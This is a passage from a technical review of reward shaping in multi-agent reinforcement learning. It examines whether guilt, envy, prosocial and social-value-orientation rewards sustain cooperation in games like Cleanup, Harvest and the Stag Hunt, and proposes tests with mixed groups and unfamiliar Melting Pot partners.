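Perera and colleagues study a bonus that comes entirely from the designer. In their simplest game, two households each want to run an appliance at the same preferred time. If both do, each has a congestion cost of 1. If only one moves to another time, its cost is $1+p$ and the other's is 0, where $p$ is between 0 and 1. If both move, each has a cost of $2+p$. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both to stay at the preferred time, but the households would do better by taking turns. An agent gets the bonus for accepting a cost to help others, provided that its own costs and everyone else's are below their recent averages.

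The researchers ran 1,000 replicator simulations for each setting, with $p = 0.5$. The probability $\delta$ that the game continues for another round also measures how much the players care about the future. At $\delta = 0.51$, most populations without the bonus ended up never taking turns, while populations with the bonus converged on turn-taking, which cuts average costs by about 25 per cent.

The simulations do not test removing the bonus, but the model can be used to predict the result. Turn-taking is an equilibrium of the original game only if $p$ is less than $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.51$ this condition barely holds. The household that moves away first has an average discounted cost of $1.5/1.51 \approx 0.993$ per round, compared with 1 if it refuses to take turns. Once the bonus is gone, its only incentive to cooperate is this saving of less than 1 per cent, which a little exploration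 by its partner could wipe out. At $\delta = 0.95$ the saving is 23 per cent, so turn-taking should be much more stable. Perera and colleagues also report that the bonus produces cooperation at very low values of $\delta$. Where $\delta$ is below $p$, turn-taking should end after the bonus is removed.

Suddenly removing the bonus could change an agent's training reward sharply. In the reinforcement learning experiments, when an agent qualified for the bonus, its training reward weighted the bonus at 0.99 and the actual cost of electricity at 0.01.

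Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequity-aversion penalties in one experiment but never removed them. The scores for social influence and prosocial rewards in the previous section also come from groups that trained with those rewards to the end, so they don't show the effect of removing the rewards.

In Harvest, a test that removes envy from the agents' reward should track fines as well as apples. Hughes and colleagues found that envious agents protected the apples by fining agents that took too many. Without envy, an agent may have little reason to give up reward to fine another agent that can then keep eating. In Lupu and Precup's version, agents gave up no reward to tag a competitor, and tagging took it out of play, so even selfish agents had a reason to keep tagging after the gifts stopped.

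## Train shaped agents alongside unshaped ones

Withdrawal removes the added reward from the whole group at once. In practice, an agent that still has its added reward may have to play with selfish learners that never had one. Training both kinds together shows whether the shaped agents can sustain cooperation in a mixed group, and which agents benefit if they do.

### Running the test

The tester trains groups of $N$ agents in which $k$ are shaped and the rest learn from extrinsic reward alone, for every $k$ from 0 to $N$. All agents learn from the start. The two kinds should differ only in their training rewards, so if the shaped agents can observe everyone's smoothed rewards, the unshaped agents should be able to as well.

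Let $R_s(k)$ and $R_u(k)$ be the average extrinsic returns of shaped and unshaped agents in a group with $k$ shaped members. If $R_u(k)$ is higher than both $R_s(k)$ and $R_u(0)$, the unshaped agents are profiting from their partners' cooperation. If both kinds earn about $R_u(0)$, cooperation has collapsed. Comparing $R_s(k)$ with $R_u(k-1)$ shows whether an agent earns more by being shaped when $k-1$ of the others are shaped.

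In the public goods game from earlier, five players have 1 point each, and every point a player contributes returns 0.5 to each player. The table uses this game to compare prosocial agents that put more than half their weight on others with guilty agents that have a guilt weight of 0.8 and no envy. Guilty agents are assumed to cooperate wherever an equilibrium allows it.

| Shaped agents | Prosocial agents earn | Their unshaped partners earn | Guilty agents earn | Their unshaped partners earn |
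|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | – | 2.5 | – |

The prosocial agents contribute in every group, so their unshaped partners always earn 1 point more than they do. Guilty agents stop contributing once two of the five players are unshaped, which protects them from exploitation but leaves everyone with 1 point. With one to three shaped agents, the prosocial groups earn more in total, but only the unshaped partners earn clearly more than they would with guilty agents.

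In the row with four guilty agents, each of them earns less than the free rider, but if one lost its guilt, cooperation would end and it would earn 1 instead of 2. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) objects that reward shaping relies on a disposition built into the agents and often leaves the source of the extra reward unexplained. The payoffs bear on this objection because, where $R_s(k)$ exceeds $R_u(k-1)$, even a designer who cares only about one agent's extrinsic return has a reason to shape that agent.

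Shaped agents have an easier time with partners they trained with than with strangers, because each side adapts to the other during training. Over millions of steps, a shaped agent can learn when its particular partners leave the field, and they can learn what it punishes, which a stranger would not know. Du and colleagues treat cooperation with new partners as a separate challenge, in which an agent has to work out whom to trust and adjust to unfamiliar conventions.

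Unlike an unfamiliar agent with a fixed policy, an unshaped learner searches for weaknesses in the shaped agent. But it defects clumsily at first, and the shaped agent can change its behaviour as its own losses grow. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this clumsiness can itself protect cooperation, because the learner may gain less from defecting than it loses by doing it badly while learning.

### Guilt and envy in Cleanup and Harvest

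The best-known experiments with inequity aversion included groups in which only some agents had the added reward. Hughes and colleagues trained five A3C agents at a time in Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent learned its own policy, using 24 copies of itself playing in parallel. The researchers tested guilt and envy separately. For comparison, they also trained agents with no added reward, which failed to cooperate in either game.

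| | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| **Cleanup** | Large improvement, but only in a largely guilty group | No improvement |
| **Harvest** | Small improvement when all five agents are guilty | Large improvement, even with one envious agent |

In Cleanup, the groups of five guilty agents each had two steady cleaners and achieved a high collective return without needing fines.

Hughes and colleagues explain that guilt gives a clear signal in this game. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty fastest by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others. An envious agent may fine a free rider, and the fines may push the free rider to try something else, but they don't make cleaning more attractive.

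Agents cooperate in Harvest by eating fewer apples. Whether an agent is ahead depends on where the apples happen to be, which changes quickly, so guilt about being ahead is a noisy signal of whether it is eating sustainably. Fines can be better targeted because agents can impose them when and where another agent is taking too many apples. One envious agent was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined the others when they defected.

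Hughes and colleagues call this way of cooperating grossly inefficient, because the group lost a huge amount of reward to fines. The number of apples eaten therefore makes the outcome look much better than the collective return does. A hit also takes far more reward from the target than from the agent that fires, so a lone enforcer could end up earning more than its unshaped partners. Reporting returns separately for shaped and unshaped agents would show whether it did.

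Delaying the penalties, as described earlier, removed the benefit in both games, which fits this account. With envy, an agent that receives the penalty long after the others have overeaten has no reason to fine them at the right moment, and Hughes and colleagues found that effective policing did not develop.

### Why guilt needs more company than envy

A simple model in the appendix of the same study helps to explain why the number of shaped agents matters so differently for guilt and envy. In the short run, a cooperator earns $c$ and a defector earns a larger amount $d$. In a large group where a share $q$ of the agents cooperate, the average payoff is $d-(d-c)q$. A defector with guilt weight $\beta$ pays a penalty on its lead over that average, so it receives

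$$d-\beta(d-c)q.$$

This is less than $c$ only if $q$ is greater than $1/\beta$. With a weight of 1.5, cooperation is the better choice when more than two thirds of the group cooperate, and below that level guilty agents defect too. In this model the weight has to be above 1, but much smaller weights can have the same effect in the actual games because the penalties for a single lead add up over many steps. The model also assumes that every defector gets the guilt penalty, but an unshaped defector still earns $d$, however many others cooperate.

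For envy, the model assumes that cooperators and defectors both lose reward in proportion to how far the average is above a cooperator's payoff, a gap of $(d-c)(1-q)$. If $f_c$ and $f_d$ are the rates at which they lose it, they receive

$$c-f_c(d-c)(1-q) \quad\text{and}\quad d-f_d(d-c)(1-q).$$

Cooperation is now the better choice if $q$ is less than $1-1/(f_d-f_c)$. If the two rates differ by 2, for instance, cooperating is better until half the group cooperates, and defecting is better after that. Guilt can therefore keep a cooperative group together but can't start one from a few cooperators, while punishment is most effective when cooperators are rare.

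Punishment works only if defectors lose more from it than cooperators do, and Hughes and colleagues give two reasons why they might. In Harvest, keeping away from an enforcer may leave more apples to regrow. Enforcers may also avoid fining one another for fear of retaliation. But punishment has to get started, and they argue that this happens in games where agents learn to defect early, such as Harvest. In Cleanup, they argue, agents cooperate at first, so guilt is better suited to that game.

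### Exploitation or collapse

Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable". Their evidence is that cooperation required every agent in the group to be guilty. Elsewhere in the paper, they say only that guilty agents must make up a large proportion of the group. The difference matters because a group of four guilty agents and one unshaped agent would test exploitation most directly.

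The evidence also fits collapse better than exploitation. A free rider in Cleanup profits only while somebody else cleans. If the guilty agents respond by giving up, the apples stop growing and the free rider gets nothing, as with three guilty agents in the table above. To show exploitation, the study would have to find that the unshaped agent earns more in the mixed group than it does among other unshaped agents. The study's measures, such as collective return, equality and total waste cleaned, describe the whole group, so they can't identify who profited. An unshaped agent may still have profited until the cleaners learned to leave the river. Plotting each agent's return over training would show whether it did.

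Other studies do report the two sides separately. *A mechanism to promote social behaviour in household load balancing* (2020) simulates households that exchange time slots for using electricity. The population starts with equal numbers of social and selfish households, and the mix changes as they learn at the end of each day. In one version, social households accept every exchange that does not make them worse off. They do nearly as well as possible among themselves, but when they are mixed with selfish households, their satisfaction falls and the selfish households' satisfaction rises. The population as a whole also does worse. So even agents that never agree to a harmful exchange can do worse if their partners take favours without returning them.

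Both kinds of failure occurred in the mixed arena in OpenSocialJax, where Guo and colleagues had five different language models play together, each controlling one agent. The models received no added social reward and adapted by keeping notes from one trial to the next instead of by further training, so they are only a rough substitute for shaped and unshaped learners.

In the Cleanup-like game, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning and did a growing share of the work, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The mixed team gathered more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own. But Claude earned far less than it did among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. In the Harvest-like game, Claude learned that "Apples held back mostly go to others" and then stopped holding them back. The mixed team stripped the orchard as fast as teams of the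 weaker models did, and Claude earned no more than its partners.

Comparing this with the envious agent in Harvest shows how much the method of cooperation matters. A single agent that fines the other four reduces what they gain by eating apples, while one that only leaves apples uneaten leaves more for them to eat.

### One prosocial agent in a Stag Hunt

A lone shaped agent can also succeed without punishing anyone if its partners would gain by cooperating with it. Peysakhovich and Lerer studied this case in Stag Hunts, asking whether a designer who controls only one agent could raise that agent's own return by making it care about its partner.

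In the basic game described earlier, a selfish agent hunts only if it expects its partner to hunt with probability above $(1-g)/(2-g)$, where $g$ is a lone hunter's payoff. Weighing both players' rewards equally halves this threshold, for example from $5/6$ to $5/12$ at $g=-4$. The new threshold is below $1/2$ for every value of $g$, so a prosocial agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to hunt or not always prefers to hunt. The partner then meets a hunter more often and becomes more willing to hunt itself.

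Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that making either player more prosocial enlarges the set of starting beliefs from which a pair ends up hunting. If one agent puts enough weight on its partner's payoff, the pair ends up hunting whatever its starting beliefs, because that agent would hunt even if its partner foraged. For the Stag Hunt with payoffs 4, −1, 3 and 2, the weight must exceed three quarters. At a weight of 80 per cent, for example, the agent values hunting alone at 2.2 and foraging together at 2.

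In the basic game, the required weight is 1, so the agent would have to ignore its own reward completely. Equal weighting therefore makes cooperation more likely there but doesn't guarantee it. This is consistent with the experiments on pairs of learners, in which one prosocial agent was almost as effective as two, but some pairs still ended up foraging.

Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly avoided putting a weight above one half on the partner's reward. An agent that weights its partner's reward much more heavily than its own may learn a policy that is bad for itself and inefficient for the pair. With equal weights, it gives up reward only when the pair's total rises.

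How much a single prosocial agent helps depends on who interacts with whom. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a network, where each chose one action per round and played it against all its neighbours. In a star network, making just the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone would hunt, since each outer agent plays only with the centre. When all five were connected, one prosocial agent had little effect. Each selfish agent in that network has four neighbours, and only one of them is a committed hunter. At $g=-4$, the other three would have to hunt about 78 per cent of the time for hunting to be worthwhile.

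In a harder five-player game, each agent's effort lowers its own payoff, but the benefit depends on whoever puts in the least. Coordination was poor even when all five agents were prosocial. An agent that raises its effort alone lowers its payoff without increasing the benefit, so the others have no reason to follow.

The researchers also tried four larger two-player games, including a version of Atari Pong. A single prosocial agent clearly helped in a grid game also called Harvest, which has different rules from the one above. A young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it, and a mature plant gives 2 points to both players. Agents that move at random often pick mature plants by chance, so once one agent waits, its partner easily learns to wait as well.

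In a grid version of the Stag Hunt, one prosocial agent made little difference. The stag chases the nearest agent, and the agents can learn that hunting together is worthwhile only if the other one happens to reach the same square at the same moment. The chased agent usually gets hurt before that happens and learns to stay away, even if it is prosocial. Two prosocial agents did better because each also had a reason to save the other from being caught alone.

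These results depend on the partner learning. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that the agent would do better to be selfish if its partner does not adapt enough to start hunting, and that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma where cooperation is not already an equilibrium.

### Mixed social value orientations

McKee and colleagues trained larger populations, each with 30 agents, in which agents cared about others to different degrees. They drew five agents at random for every episode. This is a harder test than training the same five together because an agent could not rely on fixed partners. In some populations all the agents had the same target angle, while in others the targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°.

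| Target angles | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations of pure altruists had high collective returns, but a few agents received most of the reward. Every agent preferred that the others get the apples, so a small number ended up specializing in eating them. In Cleanup, the mixed populations with an average of 75° earned more than three times as much as the altruists and shared the reward far more equally.

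The study did not include populations in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the improvement in Cleanup could come from the average angle rather than the mixture. McKee and colleagues also tested whether a wider spread of angles went with a higher median return. They found a small effect in HarvestPatch when the average angle was high, and no significant effect in Cleanup.

These populations also don't mix shaped agents with unshaped ones. The largest standard deviation was about 11°, so a target of 0° would be more than six standard deviations below the mean in a population averaging 75°. The least social agents in such a population were still strongly prosocial.

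The more prosocial agents did more of the work. McKee and colleagues examined one population per game, each with target angles averaging 75°. In Cleanup, an agent with a target ten degrees higher cleaned about 17 more units of pollution per episode. Agents with higher targets also tended to go to the river while apples were still in view, before the shortage became severe. In HarvestPatch, they more often left the last apple in a patch uneaten and kept further away from other agents. In both games, they tended to earn less than the rest of their group, though everyone may still have earned more than in a selfish population.

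In a follow-up study, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) tested more directly how a selfish learner behaves with prosocial partners. They trained four agents with targets of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° in repeated two-player games, then froze these agents and trained an unshaped learner against them. This test was harsher on the shaped agents than training both sides together, because only the learner could adapt.

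In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learner always defected, even against partners that cooperated, as the payoffs predict. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its victim gets 0. The cooperative agents trained on a weighted sum of their own reward and the other player's, with the cosine of the target angle as the first weight and the sine as the second. At 60°, cooperating with a defector is worth 4.3 to such an agent and defecting is worth 1.4, so it cooperates with everyone. A selfish learner therefore does best by defecting, which earns it 5 points instead of 3.

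In the Stag Hunt, the same kind of learner trained with prosocial partners and learned from the game's own payoffs. It developed a conditional policy, tending to hunt with partners that hunted and forage with those that foraged. When Madhushani and colleagues trained it with selfish agents instead, it learned to forage with everyone, because those partners gave it no chance to discover that hunting could be worthwhile.

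These experiments suggest that a shaped minority can be enough when it can punish unshaped agents, so that they lose by defecting, as in Harvest. It may also be enough when cooperation is already an equilibrium, so that unshaped agents gain by joining in, as in the Stag Hunt.

Neither condition is enough on its own. Agents in Cleanup could also fine one another, but no agent learned to clean from being fined. In the fully connected Stag Hunt, one reliable hunter was too small a part of each agent's experience to matter. If neither condition holds, shaped agents either keep cooperating and support free riders, or stop and leave the group no better off than before.

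### Agents with unequal opportunities

So far the agents have differed in their training rewards but not in what they could earn. Demir and colleagues show that inequity aversion and social value orientation can encourage defection when some agents have better opportunities than others. In one of their examples, a Prisoner's Dilemma, the second prisoner gets five extra years in prison for a previous conviction.

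| | Second prisoner cooperates | Second prisoner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First prisoner cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First prisoner defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

The second prisoner is behind in every cell, so guilt never applies to it. The envy penalty, though meant to support fairness, adds to its temptation to defect. If the first prisoner cooperates, the second can defect to save itself a year and also cut the gap between them from five years to two.

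The same problem appeared when Demir and colleagues trained ten deep Q-learning agents in a version of Harvest where a hit from the beam removed an agent from play for 25 steps. Five agents got 1.5 points per apple and the other five got 0.5. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents received penalties so large that they stopped moving. The high-reward agents took the remaining apples at a sustainable pace, so their sustainability score was high even though half the group was inactive.

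Under social value orientation, high-reward and low-reward agents fired the beam equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were targeting them to narrow the gap in rewards. When five agents had a wider beam and rewards for apples were equal, inequity aversion increased the difference in returns between the two kinds of agent.

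To fix this, they compare how well each agent is doing within its own range. They take the agent's current smoothed reward, subtract its lowest value so far, and divide by the gap between its highest and lowest values. An agent therefore scores 1 at its own best level and 0 at its own worst. In the prison example, scaling each player's payoffs this way gives both prisoners 0.67 for mutual cooperation and 0.33 for mutual defection, which turns the game back into an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. The full method also lets the designer give stronger social penalties to agents with more influence on the environment. When the method was used in Harvest with unequal apple rewards, the low-reward agents started harvesting again under inequity aversion, and the targeted attacks stopped under social value orientation. In Coins, a game where taking the other agent's coin harms that agent, both kinds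 learned to collect only their own coins.

All the agents in these experiments had the same type of added reward. If some partners are unshaped, measuring each agent's reward against its own maximum could hide exploitation. A cleaner that has only ever eaten a few apples has a low maximum, so it could seem as well off as the partner that eats nearly everything. A tester who mixes shaped and unshaped agents should also keep the raw returns and repeat the test with the shaped agents in each role. Otherwise, a difference caused by the roles could look like an effect of the added reward.

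## Pair the trained agents with unfamiliar partners

The next test freezes the trained agents, places them among partners they have never met, and compares their extrinsic returns with those they earned in their own group. This removes the millions of steps that each side has in mixed training to adjust to the other.

### The Melting Pot protocol

Melting Pot calls a game's map, objects and rules its substrate. A scenario combines a substrate with a particular set of unfamiliar partners, and researchers may not train on it. The agents under test are the focal population, the unfamiliar partners are the background population, and only focal returns count towards the score. Focal agents are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode, though some scenarios have equal numbers of focal and background agents. In universalisation mode, every player is a copy of one focal policy.

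The tester draws each focal player independently from the trained population, so a group can contain two copies of one agent and none of another. This penalises populations with a fixed division of labour. If two of seven agents do all the cleaning in Cleanup, a scenario with four focal places gets fewer than two cleaners in about 68 per cent of draws. The harvest may then fail even if no stranger takes advantage of anyone.

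The unfamiliar partners are bots that were also trained by reinforcement learning, many of them with added rewards. Leibo and colleagues rewarded these bots for particular events in the game, then used simple scripts to combine the resulting behaviours. For example, one bot cleans the river only while other players are cleaning. The researchers watched each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and rejected those that did not behave as intended.

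Raw returns from different scenarios are hard to compare because agents can earn much more with some strangers than with others. Leibo and colleagues therefore rescaled the returns in each scenario so that the worst agent scored 0 and the best scored 1. The worst was usually an agent that acted at random, and the best was usually an "exploiter", which had trained directly in that scenario on its own reward.

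### Hiding the other players' rewards

Melting Pot lets agents see one another's rewards and observations during training but not during the test. A training method can use this information as long as the finished policy works without it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses the partner's rewards in training, but the finished model acts only on its own observations.

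The test is harder to interpret when the policy takes the other agents' rewards as an input, as it did for the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues. Such an agent could identify a free rider in Cleanup by its high rewards, without watching what it does. If the rewards are still supplied during the test, a good score might show only that the agent can use this information, which strangers outside the laboratory rarely provide. Blanking out the rewards at test time doesn't fix this, because the network then receives an input it never learned to handle. A fair test needs agents that trained without this input from the start, or that learned to estimate the others' rewards from what they could see.

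### The 2021 results

Leibo and colleagues trained three algorithms on 21 games and tested them in more than 80 scenarios. The algorithms were A3C, V-MPO (then among the strongest methods on many single-agent benchmarks) and OPRE, which its designers built for games with several agents. Every agent trained for a billion steps. Each algorithm also had a prosocial variant that trained on the group's average reward, except in zero-sum games, where that average is always zero.

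Several of the games put a payoff table inside a grid world. Eight players collect resources that stand for the options in the table, such as stag and hare, and receive payoffs when they meet in pairs. A player's return therefore depends on both what it plays and how often it meets others. In Bach or Stravinsky, both players gain by choosing the same option, but they prefer different options.

| Average return | Stag Hunt: own group | Stag Hunt: visiting stag players | Stag Hunt: visiting hare players | Bach or Stravinsky: own group | Bach or Stravinsky: visiting Bach players |
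|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 29.8 | 34.2 | 28.6 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| A3C, prosocial | 26.0 | 20.9 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 1.9 |
| OPRE | 29.5 | 34.1 | 26.4 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| OPRE, prosocial | 41.6 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 10.6 | 1.6 |

The prosocial variants of A3C and OPRE scored about as well as the selfish versions, or better, when they played in their own groups. With unfamiliar partners, their scores were much closer to those of a random agent, which earned between 1 and 3 in the two Stag Hunt scenarios.

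Leibo and colleagues explain that the prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. The results with hare players fit this explanation, but the results with stag and Bach players don't. Stag players cooperate, and the right response is to hunt stag with them. Yet prosocial OPRE earned less than half as much with them as with its training partners, while selfish OPRE earned more. Bach players aren't defectors either, since both players gain when their choices match.

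The group reward may be part of the cause. An agent that trains on the group's average reward gains as much when two others meet as when it meets a partner itself, so it has little reason to learn to seek partners out. Not seeking them out would lower its score once the test counted only its own return. Leibo and colleagues also ran each algorithm only once per game, so luck may account for some of the differences.

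Across the suite, prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones. The main exception was Clean Up, a seven-player version of Cleanup, where only the prosocial variants did significantly better than random.

However, in scenarios where focal agents did not outnumber the strangers, the strangers usually earned more on average with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. The exceptions were games about cooking and chemical reactions, where the prosocial agents had never learned the task properly. In Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, prosocial visitors greatly raised the strangers' average return but made their returns slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues suggest the inequality arose because not every stranger could find a prosocial agent to exploit.

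### Exploitation or unfamiliarity

If an agent's score drops when it plays with selfish strangers, they may have exploited it, or it may play badly with any new partner. Testing it with unfamiliar partners who cooperate helps distinguish these explanations. If its score falls just as far with them, selfishness does not explain the drop.

The type of cooperator matters. The table below gives the average payoff per round in a long repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1. The conditional cooperators play tit-for-tat.

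| Agent under test | Own group | Unfamiliar, always cooperate | Unfamiliar, conditional cooperators | Unfamiliar, always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 3 | about 1 |
| Acts at random with strangers | 3 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Defects on anyone who doesn't give its group's signal | 3 | 4 | about 1 | about 1 |

The confused agent and the hostile one both outscore the two that cooperate when their partners always cooperate, so such partners are a poor control in this game, at least if the tester looks only at the score. Conditional cooperators are much more informative, because an agent keeps its 3 points with them only if it cooperates. Once an agent has passed that test, its score against defectors shows whether it can protect itself. In a Stag Hunt, partners who always cooperate are a good control too, because hunting the stag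 is also the selfish choice when the partner hunts it.

Melting Pot's Prisoner's Dilemma includes two scenarios that suit this comparison. In both, six focal agents play with two strangers, who cooperate in one scenario and defect in the other.

| Average return | Own group | With two unfamiliar cooperators | With two unfamiliar defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 7.1 | 10.7 | 7.4 |
| A3C, prosocial | 20.0 | 13.7 | 6.3 |
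| OPRE | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 |
| OPRE, prosocial | 22.8 | 11.9 | 6.6 |
| V-MPO | 7.3 | 10.8 | 7.0 |
| V-MPO, prosocial | 18.6 | 13.8 | 6.2 |

Prosocial A3C earned 13.7 less with two defectors than in its own group, and 6.3 less with two cooperators. The second loss is 46 per cent of the first. The corresponding share is 67 per cent for OPRE and 39 per cent for V-MPO. So about half of the loss that looks like exploitation also occurs with unfamiliar partners who cooperate. These shares are rough, because the bots may also have gathered resources faster or met other players less often than the agents they replaced.

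Conditional cooperators also have to react quickly enough to penalize defection. One scenario put a single visitor among seven bots that cooperated until partners had defected on them twice, then defected for the rest of the episode. Selfish A3C earned 52.3 there and prosocial A3C earned 8.7. When the bots instead stopped cooperating after one defection, the selfish agent earned 32.9 and the prosocial agent earned 9.1. An agent that meets seven bots that tolerate a first defection can exploit several of them in turn before they all stop cooperating.

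Clean Up needs a different reading. These are the returns for V-MPO.

| Scenario | Selfish | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Own group of seven | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Three visitors with four bots that mostly clean | 280.5 | 354.5 |
| Six residents with one bot that cleans if someone else does | 65.8 | 250.5 |
| Four residents with three free riders | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Seven copies of one policy | 0.9 | 13.5 |

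The prosocial agents did well with both kinds of unfamiliar cleaner, so unfamiliarity alone did not hurt their performance. Their return collapsed with free riders, but it was even lower when they played only with copies of themselves, so the collapse is not clear evidence of exploitation. These agents had evidently divided the work, and a group drawn at random often had too few or too many cleaners. To measure how much the free riders themselves lowered the return, a tester could keep the same four focal agents and replace the free riders with bots that do nothing.

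In the 16-player open version of Commons Harvest, prosocial V-MPO earned 65.7 in its own group and 65.9 among copies of itself, so specialisation doesn't explain why it did worse with strangers. Its return fell to 24.5 when two of the players were strangers that overharvested and fired their beams at others, and to 13.4 when six were. Selfish V-MPO earned about 16 in every case, so with six such strangers the restrained agents did worse than agents with no restraint. The scenarios for this version don't include unfamiliar agents that harvest with restraint, so the control is missing.

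A related game, the partnership version of Commons Harvest, includes a test with reliable partners. Two agents have to guard a room's two entrances together and share the apples inside. To make the partners reliable, Leibo and colleagues penalised bots in training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room, so each bot learned to keep to its own side. Prosocial V-MPO earned 45.3 in its own group but only 4.6 when four of its agents joined twelve of these partners. Selfish V-MPO earned 35.1 in the same role, so a much higher score was possible. Exploitation probably doesn't explain the prosocial agents' low score, because these partners guard an entrance and leave half the apples.

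A tester can also make unfamiliar cooperators by training a second group with the same added reward and a different random seed. The second group then has the same incentive but different habits. The number of focal places should stay the same in every condition, and the tester should also run each condition with an unshaped agent, trained without the added reward, in those places. Even an ideal agent earns less among defectors than among cooperators, so a lower score alone doesn't show exploitation. The evidence is much stronger if the shaped agent earns less than the unshaped agent does with the same strangers, and the strangers earn more with the shaped agent than with the unshaped one.

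### Later results on Melting Pot

Agapiou and colleagues repeated the experiments on a larger suite of more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, training each algorithm three times per game. As before, prosocial agents did worse overall and were the only ones to clearly beat random play in Clean Up. But this time they scored best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, and the open and partnership versions of Commons Harvest.

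Prosocial rewards therefore do not always produce the poor results seen in the 2021 Stag Hunt. Between the two studies, the researchers added a reward-rescaling component to A3C and OPRE, retuned the settings and revised the scenarios. Any of these changes could have reversed the ranking. Agapiou and colleagues describe the scores as a rough guide to what standard methods achieve without careful tuning.

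They also show how rescaled scores can mislead. In Coins, none of the algorithms had learned to cooperate, but they all seemed to do well because the random agent they were compared with had done so badly. In one set of cooking scenarios, the random agent scored highest because it stayed out of the way of competent strangers.

A public contest in 2023 tested whether other researchers could do better. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that 23 teams reached the final stage, which used 51 unseen scenarios in four games. Eight teams beat the best earlier algorithm. The winning entry was a set of rules that its designer had written by hand for each game, and it involved no learning.

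The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how those rules worked. In Clean Up, the winner's agents lined up along a wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others went to harvest. In Territory, where players claim walls by colouring them, each agent started with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. The agents treated any neighbour that did not do the same as a stranger and attacked it when they could reach it.

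This is the hostile agent from the table above, and the contest's scoring favoured it. The ranking counted only focal returns, and teams that ranked high often left the background population with little. In one episode, two focal agents eliminated the only stranger and then shared the territory. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have used several measures of welfare.

Some leading teams used social rewards. One trained its Clean Up agents on the group's average reward plus a bonus for cleaning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same team gave its agents a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation and 0 for any other outcome. The team had found it hard to tell its own agents from strangers by sight, and agents that always cooperated averaged higher across the scenarios than agents that always defected. Another team trained its agents on the sum of all rewards and found that they behaved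 better once it added selfish harvesters to the training group. The entries differed in many other ways, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of any added reward.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the entries by labelling each scenario with the social abilities it demands, then estimating each entry's abilities from how well it did in each scenario. The top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that demanded no prosocial ability, and some lower-scoring entries were better at cooperating. A high average score can therefore come from doing well in scenarios that don't test cooperation.

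Papers that use Melting Pot do not always run this test. *CoDreamer* (2024) trains and evaluates agents on the original games only, with one shared reward and no unfamiliar partners. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains on five games and tests on a sixth, so a low score could come from the new game rather than the new partners.

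### Mixing frozen policies in every proportion

Melting Pot's scenarios use only a few mixtures of focal agents and strangers. Willis and colleagues (2025) tried every mixture of two kinds of frozen policy, after measuring how much reward agents had to share before they cooperated.

Willis and colleagues trained groups of seven agents with PPO in Commons Harvest and Clean Up, starting with one player and adding one at a time. At this stage each agent kept all of its own reward. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four harvested sustainably, but groups of five or more depleted the apples. The researchers then made the agents share a growing fraction of their reward, training for 18 million steps at each level. Starting from selfish groups made the test demanding, because the agents had to abandon habits that already suited them.

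| Share of own reward kept | Commons Harvest: total | Clean Up: total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated self-interest level, the largest share agents can keep and still cooperate, is about 0.29 in Commons Harvest and 0.25 in Clean Up. At these levels, an agent weights its own reward two and a half times as heavily as each of the other players' rewards in Commons Harvest, and twice as heavily in Clean Up. The estimates come from five runs per game and are not very precise. In Clean Up, a share of 0.29 failed the statistical test only narrowly.

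To test mixed groups, Willis and colleagues took cooperative policies from a group trained at the self-interest level and selfish policies from a group that shared nothing. They froze both and ran 225 episodes for each number of cooperators from zero to seven.

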